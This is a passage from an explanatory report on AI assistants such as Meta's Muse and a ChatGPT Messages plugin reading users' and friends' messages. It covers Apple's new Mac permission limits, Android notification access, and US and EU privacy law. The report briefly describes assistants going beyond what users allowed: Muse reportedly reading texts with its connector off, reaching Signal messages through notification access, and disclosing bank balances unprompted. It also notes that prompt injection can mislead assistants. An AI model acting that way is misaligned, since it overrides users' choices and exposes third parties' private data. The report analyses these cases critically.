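It is hard to judge so far how well the split keeps agents out of the Accessibility category. In *System & App Protection Override*, Tsai (2026) was confused that Apple's settings still describe the category as letting apps "control apps as if they were you". Developers of assistive tools can ask Apple for an entitlement, a special approval built into the app, that keeps the simpler procedure for new installations. Backup developers can do the same for Full Disk Access. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, Apple had not published the details as of mid-November,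 and until it does, known assistive and backup apps keep their old behaviour without an entitlement. An agent's maker might well present its product as a voice-control tool, and Apple's reviewers would have to decide whether it was one.

The biggest gap is that the new rules apply only to new requests, so permissions people granted before the update remain in force. Someone who gave Muse or ChatGPT's plugin Full Disk Access in September will not see the new explanations unless they revoke the permission and start again. People who clicked through the old screens without reading them are the least likely to do that.

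### The routes to Ben's messages, before and after

| Route on the Mac | Up to macOS 27.2 | In macOS 27.3, for new grants |
|---|---|---|
| Messages database | Full Disk Access, with one switch | Full Disk Access after several confirmations, or chosen folders only |
| Operating the Messages app | One permission for all apps | Ben can choose the apps and leave out Messages |
| A picture of an open chat | Screen recording or accessibility permission | The accessibility route takes a clearer grant; Apple announced no change to the separate screen recording permission |
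| An assistant running inside Terminal | Shares Terminal's Full Disk Access | The same, if Terminal already had it |
| Messages already uploaded | Outside the control of macOS | The same |

Apple still lets a determined user open any of these routes. But it has made it much easier to refuse part of the access that the first two give, which matters more for people like Ben who never meant to share their messages.

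The new limits' effect on screenshots of an open chat is the least certain. In the Signal tests, Muse combined accessibility with screenshots. A new Muse user on macOS 27.3 could leave Signal off the list of apps Muse may control, which should prevent Muse from bringing a conversation to the front. But if Ben has left the conversation open and Muse has the screen recording permission, a screenshot would probably still include it.

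Apple had closed a different route before the October notice, in the first release of macOS 27. It moved the database that records a user's permissions to a place that apps with Full Disk Access cannot reach, according to a developer's post that Tsai quotes in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*. Until then, an attacker with Full Disk Access could alter the user's other privacy settings. The same release also stops apps by default from opening data that belongs to another developer's apps, where macOS used to ask the user, according to *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*. This prevents users from approving such access by reflex.

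### No equivalent on Android

Google does not appear to have made a comparable change to notification access, the permission Muse used to read Signal messages on an Android phone. Google's recent restrictions on login codes and on the accessibility permission address other risks. Since version 13, Android has made it harder for apps from outside an app store to get notification access, but this doesn't affect an assistant installed from Google Play.

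Apple's timing would be the most useful thing for Android to copy. When Ben grants notification access, Android could ask him which apps' alerts the assistant may read. He could let Muse see delivery updates but not Signal alerts, without having to know beforehand that he had a choice. This would inconvenience makers of smartwatches and car displays, which rely on the same permission, but probably not much.

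Google has favored its own assistant less than Apple has, at least here. Gemini needs the same notification access as Muse, while Siri does not appear in the Mac's Full Disk Access list.

### The software that needs broad access

Apple's new procedure is a nuisance for developers whose software has nothing to do with AI, though Dave Nanian found that his backup program, SuperDuper, seemed to work as before. Kevin Grant, another developer quoted by Tsai, doubts that apps will handle every combination of permissions a user might grant or refuse, or that users will understand what each one means.

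Companies have had more trouble because, since macOS 27, employees can switch off an app's accessibility permission even if their employer set it. Microsoft (2026) warned customers that its Purview software, which watches for confidential data leaving a computer, needs that permission to monitor web browsers and will restrict Safari, Chrome and Firefox without it. A business user complains of "major issues" in *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, a post on Apple's developer forum. Letting employees refuse surveillance software gives them some privacy, but it may reduce the privacy of clients whose documents the software protects.

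Tsai's customers also regularly report that the permission system does not work. Some add an app to the Full Disk Access list, but it doesn't appear there. In the worst cases, they have to turn off one of the Mac's main security protections to repair the permissions database, then grant every app its permissions again. After that, they are unlikely to read the next permission dialog closely.

### Warnings that people stop seeing

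Heer gives the example of Unclack, a tiny app that mutes the microphone while its user types on a loud keyboard. It has to monitor every keystroke, and macOS has no good way to distinguish it from spyware that records passwords. If harmless utilities trigger the same red buttons as an agent from Meta, users will learn that the buttons usually don't indicate danger.

Yan's study supports part of this worry. Participants who chose to have the assistant ask before reading private information usually said yes when it asked. Apple's option to make an app ask every time could easily produce the same result. The Full Disk Access procedure is different because a user goes through it only once for each app, and because the default button is the safer choice, so someone who clicks it in a hurry grants less access.

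Gruber, who otherwise likes the changes, makes a stronger complaint about the menu bar indicator. He uses several trusted apps that control other apps, so the indicator is always on, and he expects this to make him miss an app that is misusing its access. Apple had not added an off switch by the release candidate, according to TecStudio's *Apple libera primeira versão candidata do macOS 27.3 com novos recursos* (2026). An indicator that appeared only when an app controlled something new would be more informative.

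Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, objects instead that the alerts stop agents from working unattended. He keeps a Mac with no personal data on it so that agents can build apps there. This precaution protects him better than any dialog would, but the alerts appear anyway.

### Apple as referee and competitor

The update that makes rival agents ask more carefully for access also lets Siri manage files and folders and carry out more complex tasks in Apple's apps. Viticci points out that Siri already has abilities comparable to Full Disk Access without going through the permission procedure. According to Heer, macOS 27 lets Siri use an app unless the user excludes it, while a rival starts with no access and users have to get past a row of red buttons to grant it. This may steer people towards Siri, whatever Apple intended. Heer doubts that protecting Siri was the motive, but still worries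 about companies using privacy to limit competition. European interoperability duties also address this concern.

Apple can reply that its customers already trust it with the operating system, which can read everything on the Mac, so using Siri doesn't require them to trust another company. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that a company will misuse data, but it does little to address prompt injection, which could mislead Siri as well as Muse. If Apple believes what it wrote in its annual report, it has good reason to show Siri in the same list and give users the same choice of apps and folders.

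Viticci thinks the limits could even help Apple's rivals. Someone who would never give Meta access to their whole Mac might let Muse work in one folder, if Meta supports partial access.

These objections leave open who else could enforce the limits. Connectors, approval prompts and typed instructions all depend on the assistant's maker or its model. macOS sits outside the app, so its block holds even if Meta has made a mistake, an attacker has hijacked the model, or the model has generated a plausible justification for reading the data. Reece's test showed this on a small scale. Apple's self-interest is a reason to demand that Siri face the same limits, but it doesn't weaken the block on Muse.

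Heer would prefer that lawmakers, not platform owners, set the rules, because he thinks people should be able to give a well-known company's software broad access without it acting like malware. macOS can stop Muse from opening Ben's messages, but after he grants access, macOS can't control how long Meta keeps them or what Meta uses them for.

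## What United States law requires

Heer wants lawmakers to set the rules for AI assistants, but the United States has no general federal privacy law. Regulators and users have to rely on older laws against misleading customers, wiretapping and breaking into computers. None of these laws requires an assistant's maker to put the user first. EPIC points out that the word "agent" can wrongly suggest that the software has such a duty, as a lawyer or real estate agent would.

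### The Federal Trade Commission and its order against Meta

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury.

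Under these rules, a company has probably deceived users if a privacy setting doesn't work as the company said it would, even if the cause was a bug. For example, a company might tell users that turning a connector off stops the assistant from reading their messages, when the assistant still reads them. But users can't sue under these rules, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation.

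Meta is in a weaker position than most companies because it is already under an FTC order. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling people they could limit information to their friends, when apps those friends used could still collect it. Facebook settled by accepting an order in 2012. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken that order, partly by continuing to expose the data of app users' friends. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which took effect in 2020 and lasts 20 years.

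The people in that case were in much the same position as Ana, since a friend's choice had exposed their data. But Facebook had misled them about what their own setting did. Ana has no setting in Muse, so Meta has made her no comparable promise.

The current order forbids Meta from misrepresenting, even by implication, how much control people have over the privacy of their information. Meta also has to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before releasing it, and keep a written record of each review. An outside assessor examines its privacy programme every two years. Mark Zuckerberg has to certify each quarter that the programme complies with the order, and could face civil or criminal penalties for a false certification.

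The order applies to Meta as a company, so it covers Muse. Meta should therefore have a written privacy review of Muse from before the September launch, and the FTC could request it. A court can fine Meta more than $50,000 for each violation. The order also requires Meta to get express consent before sharing private information with outside companies beyond what a user's settings allow. That requirement is less useful here because the text goes to Meta itself when Muse reads Ben's messages.

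### Whose consent counts

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intentionally intercepting the contents of a call or electronic message. One participant's prior consent is a defence unless the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or another legal wrong, so Ben's agreement is normally enough.

Courts have also read "intercept" narrowly. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002) that an interception must happen during transmission. Under that reading, an app that copies ten years of texts from a database on Ben's Mac probably does not intercept them.

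The Stored Communications Act protects messages held by a communications service, such as the mail on Google's servers. It prohibits unauthorised access to the service's systems, but users can authorise access to their own messages, as Ben does when he connects his Gmail account to an assistant. Several courts have held that a person's own computer or phone is not the kind of "facility" the Act covers, so the Act probably does not protect the copy of the same mail on Ben's Mac.

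California's Invasion of Privacy Act, passed in 1967, can require everyone's consent. One section covers reading messages in transit, and another covers eavesdropping on or recording a "confidential communication". Roughly a dozen states have a similar rule for at least some conversations. In 2006, California's Supreme Court applied the Act to calls with California clients that a brokerage's staff had recorded in Georgia. If Ana lives in Los Angeles and Ben lives in Texas, California law may therefore still apply to Ben's assistant.

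| Law | Whose consent is enough | What it covers | Damages without proof of the amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap Act | One participant's | Messages in transmission | $10,000, or $100 a day if that is more |
| Stored Communications Act | One participant's, or the service's own | Messages held by a communications service | $1,000, though some courts require proof of some loss |
| California Invasion of Privacy Act | Every participant's | Messages in transit, and confidential conversations that someone overhears or records | $5,000 per violation |

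### How a jury tested consent in the Flo case

Flo, an app for tracking periods and pregnancies, contained Meta's analytics code. The code sent Meta records of what people did in the app, including events whose names indicated how they had answered intimate questions. Users sued Flo, Meta and Google, among others. Flo and Google settled, but Meta went to trial in San Francisco.

In August 2025 the jury found that Meta had intentionally used an electronic device to eavesdrop on or record the users' conversations, that the users had reasonably expected nobody to do this, and that Meta did not have everyone's consent. Meta had argued that its terms prohibited developers from sending it sensitive health data and that users had agreed to the sharing through privacy policies. The company disagreed with the verdict.

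Flo had put Meta's code in its own app, so one party to the conversation had consented to Meta's access. That might have been a complete defence if the law had required only one party's consent. But California law also required the users' consent, and the jury did not accept that they had given it. Someone who installs an assistant is in Flo's position, and the friends who text them are in the position of Flo's users.

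Courts don't always treat tapping "agree" as consent to everything a company does afterward. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), a case about data collected by the Chrome browser, the Ninth Circuit held that judges must ask what a reasonable user would understand from the company's disclosures, not what a lawyer would conclude from carefully reading all the policies together.

But the Flo verdict is a poor guide to later cases. A jury's findings don't bind other courts. Two months later, Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in the same district, ruled against a plaintiff who had sued an eating-disorder clinic over Meta's tracking code. Chhabria found that Meta had not read the data while it was in transit. He also called the statute a mess and urged California's legislature to rewrite it.

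### When the website objects

A user's permission also may not be enough for an assistant to enter a website lawfully. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Comet runs on the user's computer, but the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out, but the assistant did not identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

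Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), supported its position. The Ninth Circuit held in that case that a website can revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In March 2026 a district judge found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to stop.

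The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) reasoned that the law punishes a person who enters a computer, and that the assistant is only a tool. The customer entered Amazon's computers, because the customer's browser contacted them and Perplexity's servers never did. The law carries criminal penalties, so the court resolved any doubt about its meaning in Perplexity's favor. Otherwise, customers might have been committing a crime by helping Perplexity gain access.

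The court called its holding narrow. It covers only what "access" means in these two laws on the facts of this case, and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions in other ways, such as under tort law. Amazon can still set terms of service for its customers. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) suggests that Amazon had a commercial motive for suing, because it designs its shop to sell people more than they came for, and an agent that buys only what the customer asked for defeats this.

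On 10 September, in what appears to be the latest ruling, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Perplexity out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon has since returned to court, alleging that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts what the company told the appeals judges. If Amazon can prove this, the factual basis of the August ruling may be weaker.

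Amazon acted against Muse without going to court. It blocked the assistant from its site on 20 September, citing security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. MediaPost reports that Meta had refused Amazon's requests to remove Muse from the shop. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* adds that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Muse therefore can't shop on Amazon even for a user who has given it full permission.

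If Amazon sued Meta, it might have a better case than it had against Perplexity. Muse's browser runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so the computer that contacts Amazon belongs to Meta. Smith left open whether a company could control its assistant in a way that amounted to entering the servers itself. Meta would presumably reply that the user still gives the order and that Meta only rents out the machine.

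### A connector that was off

Suppose Ben switches off Muse's Messages connector and Muse still reads his texts. This is close to what Aten says happened to him. The FTC would have to prove that Muse obtained messages while the connector was off and that Meta had led users to believe this could not happen. If the FTC could prove both, Meta would probably have broken the 2020 order.

The nearest precedent for a private lawsuit is *Rodriguez v. Google*. In September 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco ordered Google to pay about $425 million for collecting data about people's use of apps after they had turned off the Web & App Activity setting. The jury found that Google had invaded the users' privacy but rejected their claim under the California computer-access law that Amazon later used against Perplexity. Google had argued that the data did not identify anyone, and said it would appeal.

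The wiretapping statutes may help Ben less, even though he refused. If Muse copied old texts from his Mac, it probably did not intercept them in transmission, and the Stored Communications Act probably does not cover the Mac. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorised access to Ben's computer, but he would have to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, and investigating one laptop would rarely cost that much.

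Meta could answer that Ben turned the connector on and forgot, and its records should show whether he did. It could instead admit to a bug. That would be a reasonable defence under the Wiretap Act, which requires intent, but a poor one against the FTC. Ben would also have to show that Muse had read his messages in particular, which the plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google* could not do for Gemini.

### A broad grant and an unexpected route

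These laws apply less clearly to the Meta employee's Signal reminder. If she allowed notification access during setup without realising that it included Signal, Meta would answer that she agreed to Android's permission request and could have withdrawn the permission at any time.

Under *Calhoun*, a court would look at the screens she saw and ask what a reasonable person would have understood, so the exact wording is the most important evidence. Meta would have a strong defence if a screen mentioned "messages from your other apps, including encrypted ones", but a much weaker one if it made a general request for notifications in a row of other requests.

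The FTC could also ask whether Meta misled her by implication. Meta tells users that they control which apps Muse connects to, and she had not connected Signal. Deception would probably be a stronger argument than unfairness, because she could have avoided the harm by changing a setting if she had known where to look.

The employee's sister might have a claim in California even if the employee's consent was valid, because she never gave her own. The timing would also favor her more than Ben, since Muse received the alert as the message arrived. Meta could still argue that the transmission had ended once Signal decrypted the message and passed it to Android. Courts have not settled how the transit rule applies to notifications.

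### A clear grant over other people's messages

Ben knew what ChatGPT's Messages plugin did when he installed it, and he gave it every permission it needed. His consent satisfies both federal statutes, and OpenAI has not deceived him. These statutes do not address the ethical question of whether he was right to decide for his friends.

Ana's best chance of winning a claim is under California law. She would have to prove that her text was confidential and that OpenAI read it in transit, or eavesdropped on or recorded it, without her consent. OpenAI would answer that the plugin searches messages that arrived long ago, and that anyone who sends a text knows the recipient will have a copy. Both are good arguments for an old archive, but they are weaker if Ben schedules the plugin to read new messages as they arrive.

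OpenAI could add that ChatGPT is only Ben's tool, like a program that reads his texts aloud. Judges disagree about this. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California let customers sue over Google software that companies used to analyse their phone calls with customers, because Google allegedly could use the calls for its own purposes. Other judges have asked whether the supplier actually used the data for its own purposes. Under the *Ambriz* test, a company that can train its models on users' chats is more likely to count as an outsider. *Amazon v. Perplexity* instead treats the assistant as the user's tool, but only under the laws on computer access.

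Companies take the California statute seriously because of the possible damages. Ana sends Ben about 52 messages a year. If a court treated each message as a separate violation at $5,000, her claim would come to $260,000 a year. A court might well count the violations differently, or find none at all.

The FTC could try an unfairness case on behalf of people like Ana, who cannot avoid having their messages read. It would have to show that they suffered substantial injury and that the benefits to users did not outweigh that injury. This would be difficult unless their messages had leaked or been misused.

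### Official action up to December 2026

Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, is leading what appears to be the only public investigation of Muse by American officials, which he announced on 23 November. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Knudsen's office sent Meta a civil investigative demand, a formal request for documents that can come before a lawsuit. Other states are taking part, but the announcement did not name them. Meta has 30 days to respond, so its answer was probably not due until late December.

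Knudsen is investigating whether Meta broke Montana's consumer protection laws by failing to keep Muse safe and secure. The demand covers every document on how Meta uses Muse users' data. It also covers Meta's age checks and any profile that Muse creates "for every person in the user's life". Ana could be one of those people, so the investigation might reveal what Muse keeps about someone who never installed it.

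An investigation does not establish that Meta did anything wrong, and some of the reports behind this one remain disputed. 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* describes bank balances leaking through shared chat links, but this seems to combine two separate incidents, since the balances appeared in Muse's unprompted messages.

No private lawsuit, FTC action or letter from Congress over Muse appears to have become public by early December. The nearest action in Congress concerns another Meta product, its smart glasses. Two Democratic senators began an inquiry on 29 October into whether the glasses capture sensitive images of users and bystanders without consent and use them to train AI, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*. Texas's attorney general had opened an investigation in May into the glasses'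 collection of facial data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Attorney General investigation into Meta over alleged violations of privacy protections* (2026).

Montana's demand could settle more than a private complaint has so far, because Knudsen can ask for the connector logs, the setup screens and the text Muse's model received before it reported the bank balances. This depends on Meta having kept those records.

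## What European law requires

Montana's investigators have to show that Meta misled people or failed to keep Muse safe. A European regulator can first ask whether Meta had a legal reason to process the data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires such a reason for any use of information about an identifiable person. It has applied across the EU since 2018, and Britain kept an amended version after Brexit. The regulation protects whoever the data is about, so it covers Ana as well as Ben.

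Meta launched Muse in the EU on 7 December 2026, three months after its American launch, according to *Meet Muse* (2026). The reason for the later EU launch is unclear. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) lists iPhone, Android and the web as the launch platforms, but not the Mac, so the Mac app in Aten's dispute may not be available there. OpenAI's Apple Messages plugin also seems to be available in Europe. The technology site tbreak says it works wherever the ChatGPT Mac app does, and iClarified mentions no regional limit, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed that it is available in Europe.

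### What counts as consent

Article 4 of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes. Under Article 7, consent must be "as easy to withdraw as to give", and the company must prove that it obtained consent.

An operating-system permission does not by itself prove legal consent. If Ben turns on notification access for Muse, Android records that he turned it on, but not whether Meta told him what it would do with the text. France's regulator, the CNIL, drew the same distinction between technical permissions and legal consent in its 2024 recommendations on mobile apps.

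Suppose an assistant's setup has a single screen that reads "Allow access to your apps, messages and notifications, so we can help you and keep improving." Ben taps "Allow".

| Requirement | In plain words | Ben's tap |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | He can refuse without losing features that don't need the data | Fails if the calendar feature won't work without his messages |
| Specific | He agrees to each purpose separately | Fails, because helping Ben and improving the company's models are different purposes |
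| Informed | He knows who wants what data, and why, before he answers | Doubtful, because "notifications" doesn't tell him that Signal messages are included |
| Unambiguous | He does something that clearly means yes | Passes |
| Easy to withdraw | Stopping takes about as much effort as agreeing did | Fails if he has to find several switches in the app and in Android |

If a company's request for consent fails even one of these tests, the whole consent is invalid, and the company needs another legal basis for what it has already done.

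Muse does better than this invented screen because, according to GeekRadar, it has separate controls for connecting accounts, approving actions and allowing training. But the training control is on by default, which can't amount to consent. In the *Planet49* case of 2019, the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box doesn't show that the user consented.

Article 6 also allows Meta to process data without consent when this is necessary for a contract with the person concerned. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice read "necessary" strictly, as objectively indispensable to the main purpose of the contract. If Ben asks Muse to answer his landlord's email, reading it would pass that test, since Muse can hardly reply otherwise, but collecting every alert on Ben's phone in case one proves useful probably wouldn't.

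If Aten's dispute had arisen in Europe and Meta had relied on consent to read his messages, it would have had to prove that he consented, not just explain how the switches normally work. Article 15 also lets people demand a copy of their data. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that this right covers when and why their data was consulted. A European user could therefore ask Meta when it first copied texts from their Mac and why. If consent was the only legal basis for using the data and the user withdraws it, Article 17 also lets them demand that Meta delete the data, which turning off a permission doesn't do.

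### Purposes, defaults and sensitive data

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a company may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes. It must also limit the data to what those purposes require. A stated purpose such as "so we can help you" is too vague to limit what the company collects or how it uses the data.

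An assistant's memory is hard to reconcile with these rules, because its maker can't know in advance which details will matter. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, raised this problem in a January 2026 report on agents. The law firm Wiggin highlights the ICO's concern about systems that keep information "just because it might be useful in the future". Muse's memory fits that description. The ICO says in *Next steps* that the report contains early thinking and isn't formal guidance.

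Article 25 requires data protection by default, so unless the user changes the settings, a company may process only the data "necessary for each specific purpose". A person who skips every settings page should therefore give the company the least access. Muse's training switch looks like a breach of this rule, but Meta could argue that improving its models is a separate purpose that requires the conversations. If regulators accepted that argument, any company could avoid the rule by listing more purposes.

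Meta has narrowed what the switch covers. GeekRadar reports that the company has promised to exclude from training any interaction that contains private messages, such as emails or Instagram direct messages. That should keep the landlord's email out of training. It's less clear that the promise protects a calendar entry reading "drive Ana to biopsy", which is not a message. If Ben asked Muse only what he was doing on Tuesday, Meta might still be able to train on the answer.

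Article 9 also covers the biopsy. It prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and some other subjects unless an exception applies. The exception that best fits an assistant is "explicit consent", which must refer to the sensitive data and requires more than an ordinary tap on "Allow". Almost any mailbox contains such data. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the court held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and can't separate the items, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

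### Data on the device and messages in transit

The ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law best known for cookie banners, also applies. Article 5(3) covers "gaining of access to information already stored" on a person's device, whether or not the information is personal. A company needs the user's consent unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested.

If Ben asks ChatGPT to find a birthday in his Mac's messages, searching them is probably necessary to do what he asked. An assistant that copies his whole message database to make suggestions later is less likely to qualify for the exception. It would need consent that meets the GDPR's standard, so the single setup screen would fail here too. But this rule protects the person who uses the device, so Ana can't rely on it for the copy on Ben's Mac.

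Article 5(1) protects messages themselves by requiring EU countries to prohibit interception or surveillance of communications without the consent of "the users concerned", usually taken to mean everyone in the conversation. Since late 2020 this has covered services such as WhatsApp and Signal as well as phone calls and texts. It may not protect Ana's old messages to Ben, because the directive's preamble treats an email's transmission as complete once the recipient collects it. A search of those messages would then fall outside the rule, much as it probably does under American wiretapping laws. It is less clear whether the rule covers a notification that an assistant reads as it arrives, and the Court of Justice does not appear to have decided such a case.

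### Ben's exemption and Ana's rights

The GDPR doesn't apply to a person engaged in a "purely personal or household activity", and its preamble gives private correspondence as an example. Ben himself can therefore search Ana's messages, with or without an assistant, and owe her no explanation under this law. But the Court of Justice refused the exemption to a Swedish woman who published details about her fellow parish volunteers on a website, and to a Czech man whose security camera filmed the street. Ben would probably lose the exemption if he used the plugin on messages from his clients.

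The exemption doesn't extend to the company behind the assistant. Under the same part of the preamble, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. The company's duties to Ana depend on whether it is a "controller", which decides why and how to use data and bears most of the duties, or a "processor", which only follows a controller's instructions. OpenAI might say that it only carries out Ben's request. In that case, Ben would be the controller but exempt, and OpenAI would be a processor with few responsibilities to Ana.

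That argument weakens as the company decides more for itself. When Muse checks sources unprompted, keeps notes or supplies training data, Meta has at least partly chosen the purpose. The question is unsettled enough that the ICO asked for evidence on it this autumn, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*.

If Meta is a controller, it needs a legal reason to process Ana's text. She has not consented, and she has no contract with Meta for this. That leaves "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, restates the three conditions for relying on it in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Someone must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the person concerned must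 not outweigh it.

The law lets a company rely on someone else's legitimate interest, such as Ben's wish to have his email answered. Necessity depends on how much the assistant reads. Reading one email to write one reply is easy to defend, but reading ten years of messages is much harder. The third condition depends partly on what Ana could reasonably expect. She expects Ben to read her text and perhaps to look it up again. She may not expect a company to store it in a profile of Ben, and she has even less reason to expect the company to add it to a training set.

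Courts have been more lenient with Meta over training than this might suggest. In an urgent case in May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis and refused to stop Meta from training its models on the public posts of adults in the EU, who could object beforehand. Ana's text to Ben is different because it is private and she has no chance to object beforehand.

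Meta would find it even harder to justify using the biopsy information, because legitimate interests are not among the exceptions in Article 9. Only Ana can give explicit consent to the use of her health data, and nobody has asked her. Read literally, the prohibition would also cover ordinary services that handle other people's letters, including cloud backup, but regulators haven't enforced it that way. Article 9 is still Ana's best argument, and a European court that rejected it would have to explain why the prohibition didn't apply.

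Ana has other rights in principle. Article 14 normally requires a controller that gets someone's data from another source to inform that person within a month. An exception applies where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and the EDPB accepts that it may cover web scraping. Meta would find it harder to argue that it couldn't contact Ana, because her email includes her address. But few people would want Meta to write to 650 of Ben's acquaintances to say that it holds their messages. Ana could also object under Article 21, but she would first have to learn that Meta had her data.

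### Notifications under the Digital Markets Act

By contrast, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which applies to the largest platforms, requires Apple under Article 6(7) to give other companies free and effective access to the same iPhone and iPad functions that its own products use. In March 2025 the European Commission specified what Apple must do for connected devices, including forwarding notifications to other companies' watches. Apple challenged the decision in court.

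Privacy was a large part of Apple's objection. In December 2024 it warned that granting all of Meta's requests for access would let Meta read every message and email on a user's device. Meta answered that Apple was using privacy as an excuse to shut out competitors, though each company had a commercial interest in its own claim.

The DMA requires Apple to offer the function and allows it to take only "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its system, so Apple can't refuse a competitor merely because it expects the competitor to misuse the data. The GDPR still requires Meta to have a lawful reason for using the data it receives. But forwarding creates a way to reach messages that the iPhone had kept inaccessible, so Ana's privacy then depends on Ben's choices, Meta's conduct and a regulator's attention.

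GeekRadar reports that Meta's AI glasses are due to get the Muse agent in the coming months. If the glasses qualify for notification forwarding, Ana's texts to an iPhone could reach a device that runs Muse, subject to Apple's licence rules on how accessories handle the text. The Commission has designated the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems under this law but not macOS, so Apple's new limits on Full Disk Access fall outside these duties.

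Article 5(2) of the DMA restricts Meta as well, requiring a user's consent before it moves personal data between a designated service such as Instagram and another service it provides separately. According to the Hungarian site iTouch.hu, in *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026), Muse is not itself a designated service. Consent is probably still required when Muse draws on Instagram, for example to find fashion from saved Reels, a use Meta suggests in its announcement. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under this rule because Facebook and Instagram users had to either let Meta combine their data for advertising or pay for a subscription.

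### The AI Act and the digital omnibus

The EU's AI Act adds little on permissions. It sorts AI systems by risk, and its list of high-risk uses includes areas such as recruitment and credit scoring but not personal assistants that read mail. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. None of these rules specifies what a permission screen should contain or whose consent an assistant needs. The Act leaves the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive in force.

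Article 50 does help people on the other end of a conversation. It requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are talking to an AI, unless it's obvious. In Europe, that would have been useful to Usman, who thought he was messaging the keyboard's seller.

Changes to the consent rules are still proposals. In November 2025 the Commission presented its "digital omnibus", a package to simplify EU technology law. The part that amends the AI Act took effect in July 2026, but the part on data protection does not appear to have become law by early December. The data protection part would state in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, unless another law requires consent, and would give people an unconditional right to object. It would also add a limited exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that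 remains in an AI system despite efforts to keep it out.

Both changes would help Meta more than Ana, who can't use a right to object if she doesn't know that Muse has her messages. The exception for sensitive data would also fit an assistant badly, because Muse reads mailboxes on purpose, so it doesn't come across the biopsy by accident. Other parts of the package would move many rules on access to devices into the GDPR and make companies wait six months before repeating a request a user has refused. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor supported simplification but raised "key concerns", according to a headline on Europrivacy.

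### What the regulators have done

The EDPB doesn't appear to have issued guidance specifically on AI agents. It plans guidance on legitimate interests, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and that guidance would be directly relevant to Ana's case.

Spain's regulator, the AEPD, went further in February 2026 by publishing a guide to agentic AI that includes a "Rule of 2". According to JD Supra's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, a system should never combine three risk factors, which are nearly the same as those in Meta's Rule of Two. The AEPD followed with advice for users in October, which Hennis (2026) summarizes in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*.

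The Irish Data Protection Commission is the most important EU regulator for Muse because it leads on GDPR cases involving Meta, which has its European headquarters in Dublin. On 4 December, three days before the launch, the commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that it had spent recent weeks discussing agents and related model training with several global technology companies. Such talks can change a product before anyone uses it, but outsiders can't easily tell what a regulator asked for or failed to get. The commission could later impose a fine of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of the consent rules. No European regulator appears to have fined anyone over Muse or the ChatGPT plugin so far.

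Britain has been the most publicly active. In October the ICO said that ten AI developers had changed how they handle data, and its official Richard Nevinson warned that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. The ICO then issued *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement with the competition, financial and communications regulators on how existing law applies to personal agents. The four wrote to ministers in November about their expectations. British companies are already selling these agents, but the ICO's dedicated guidance on them is not planned until 2026/27.

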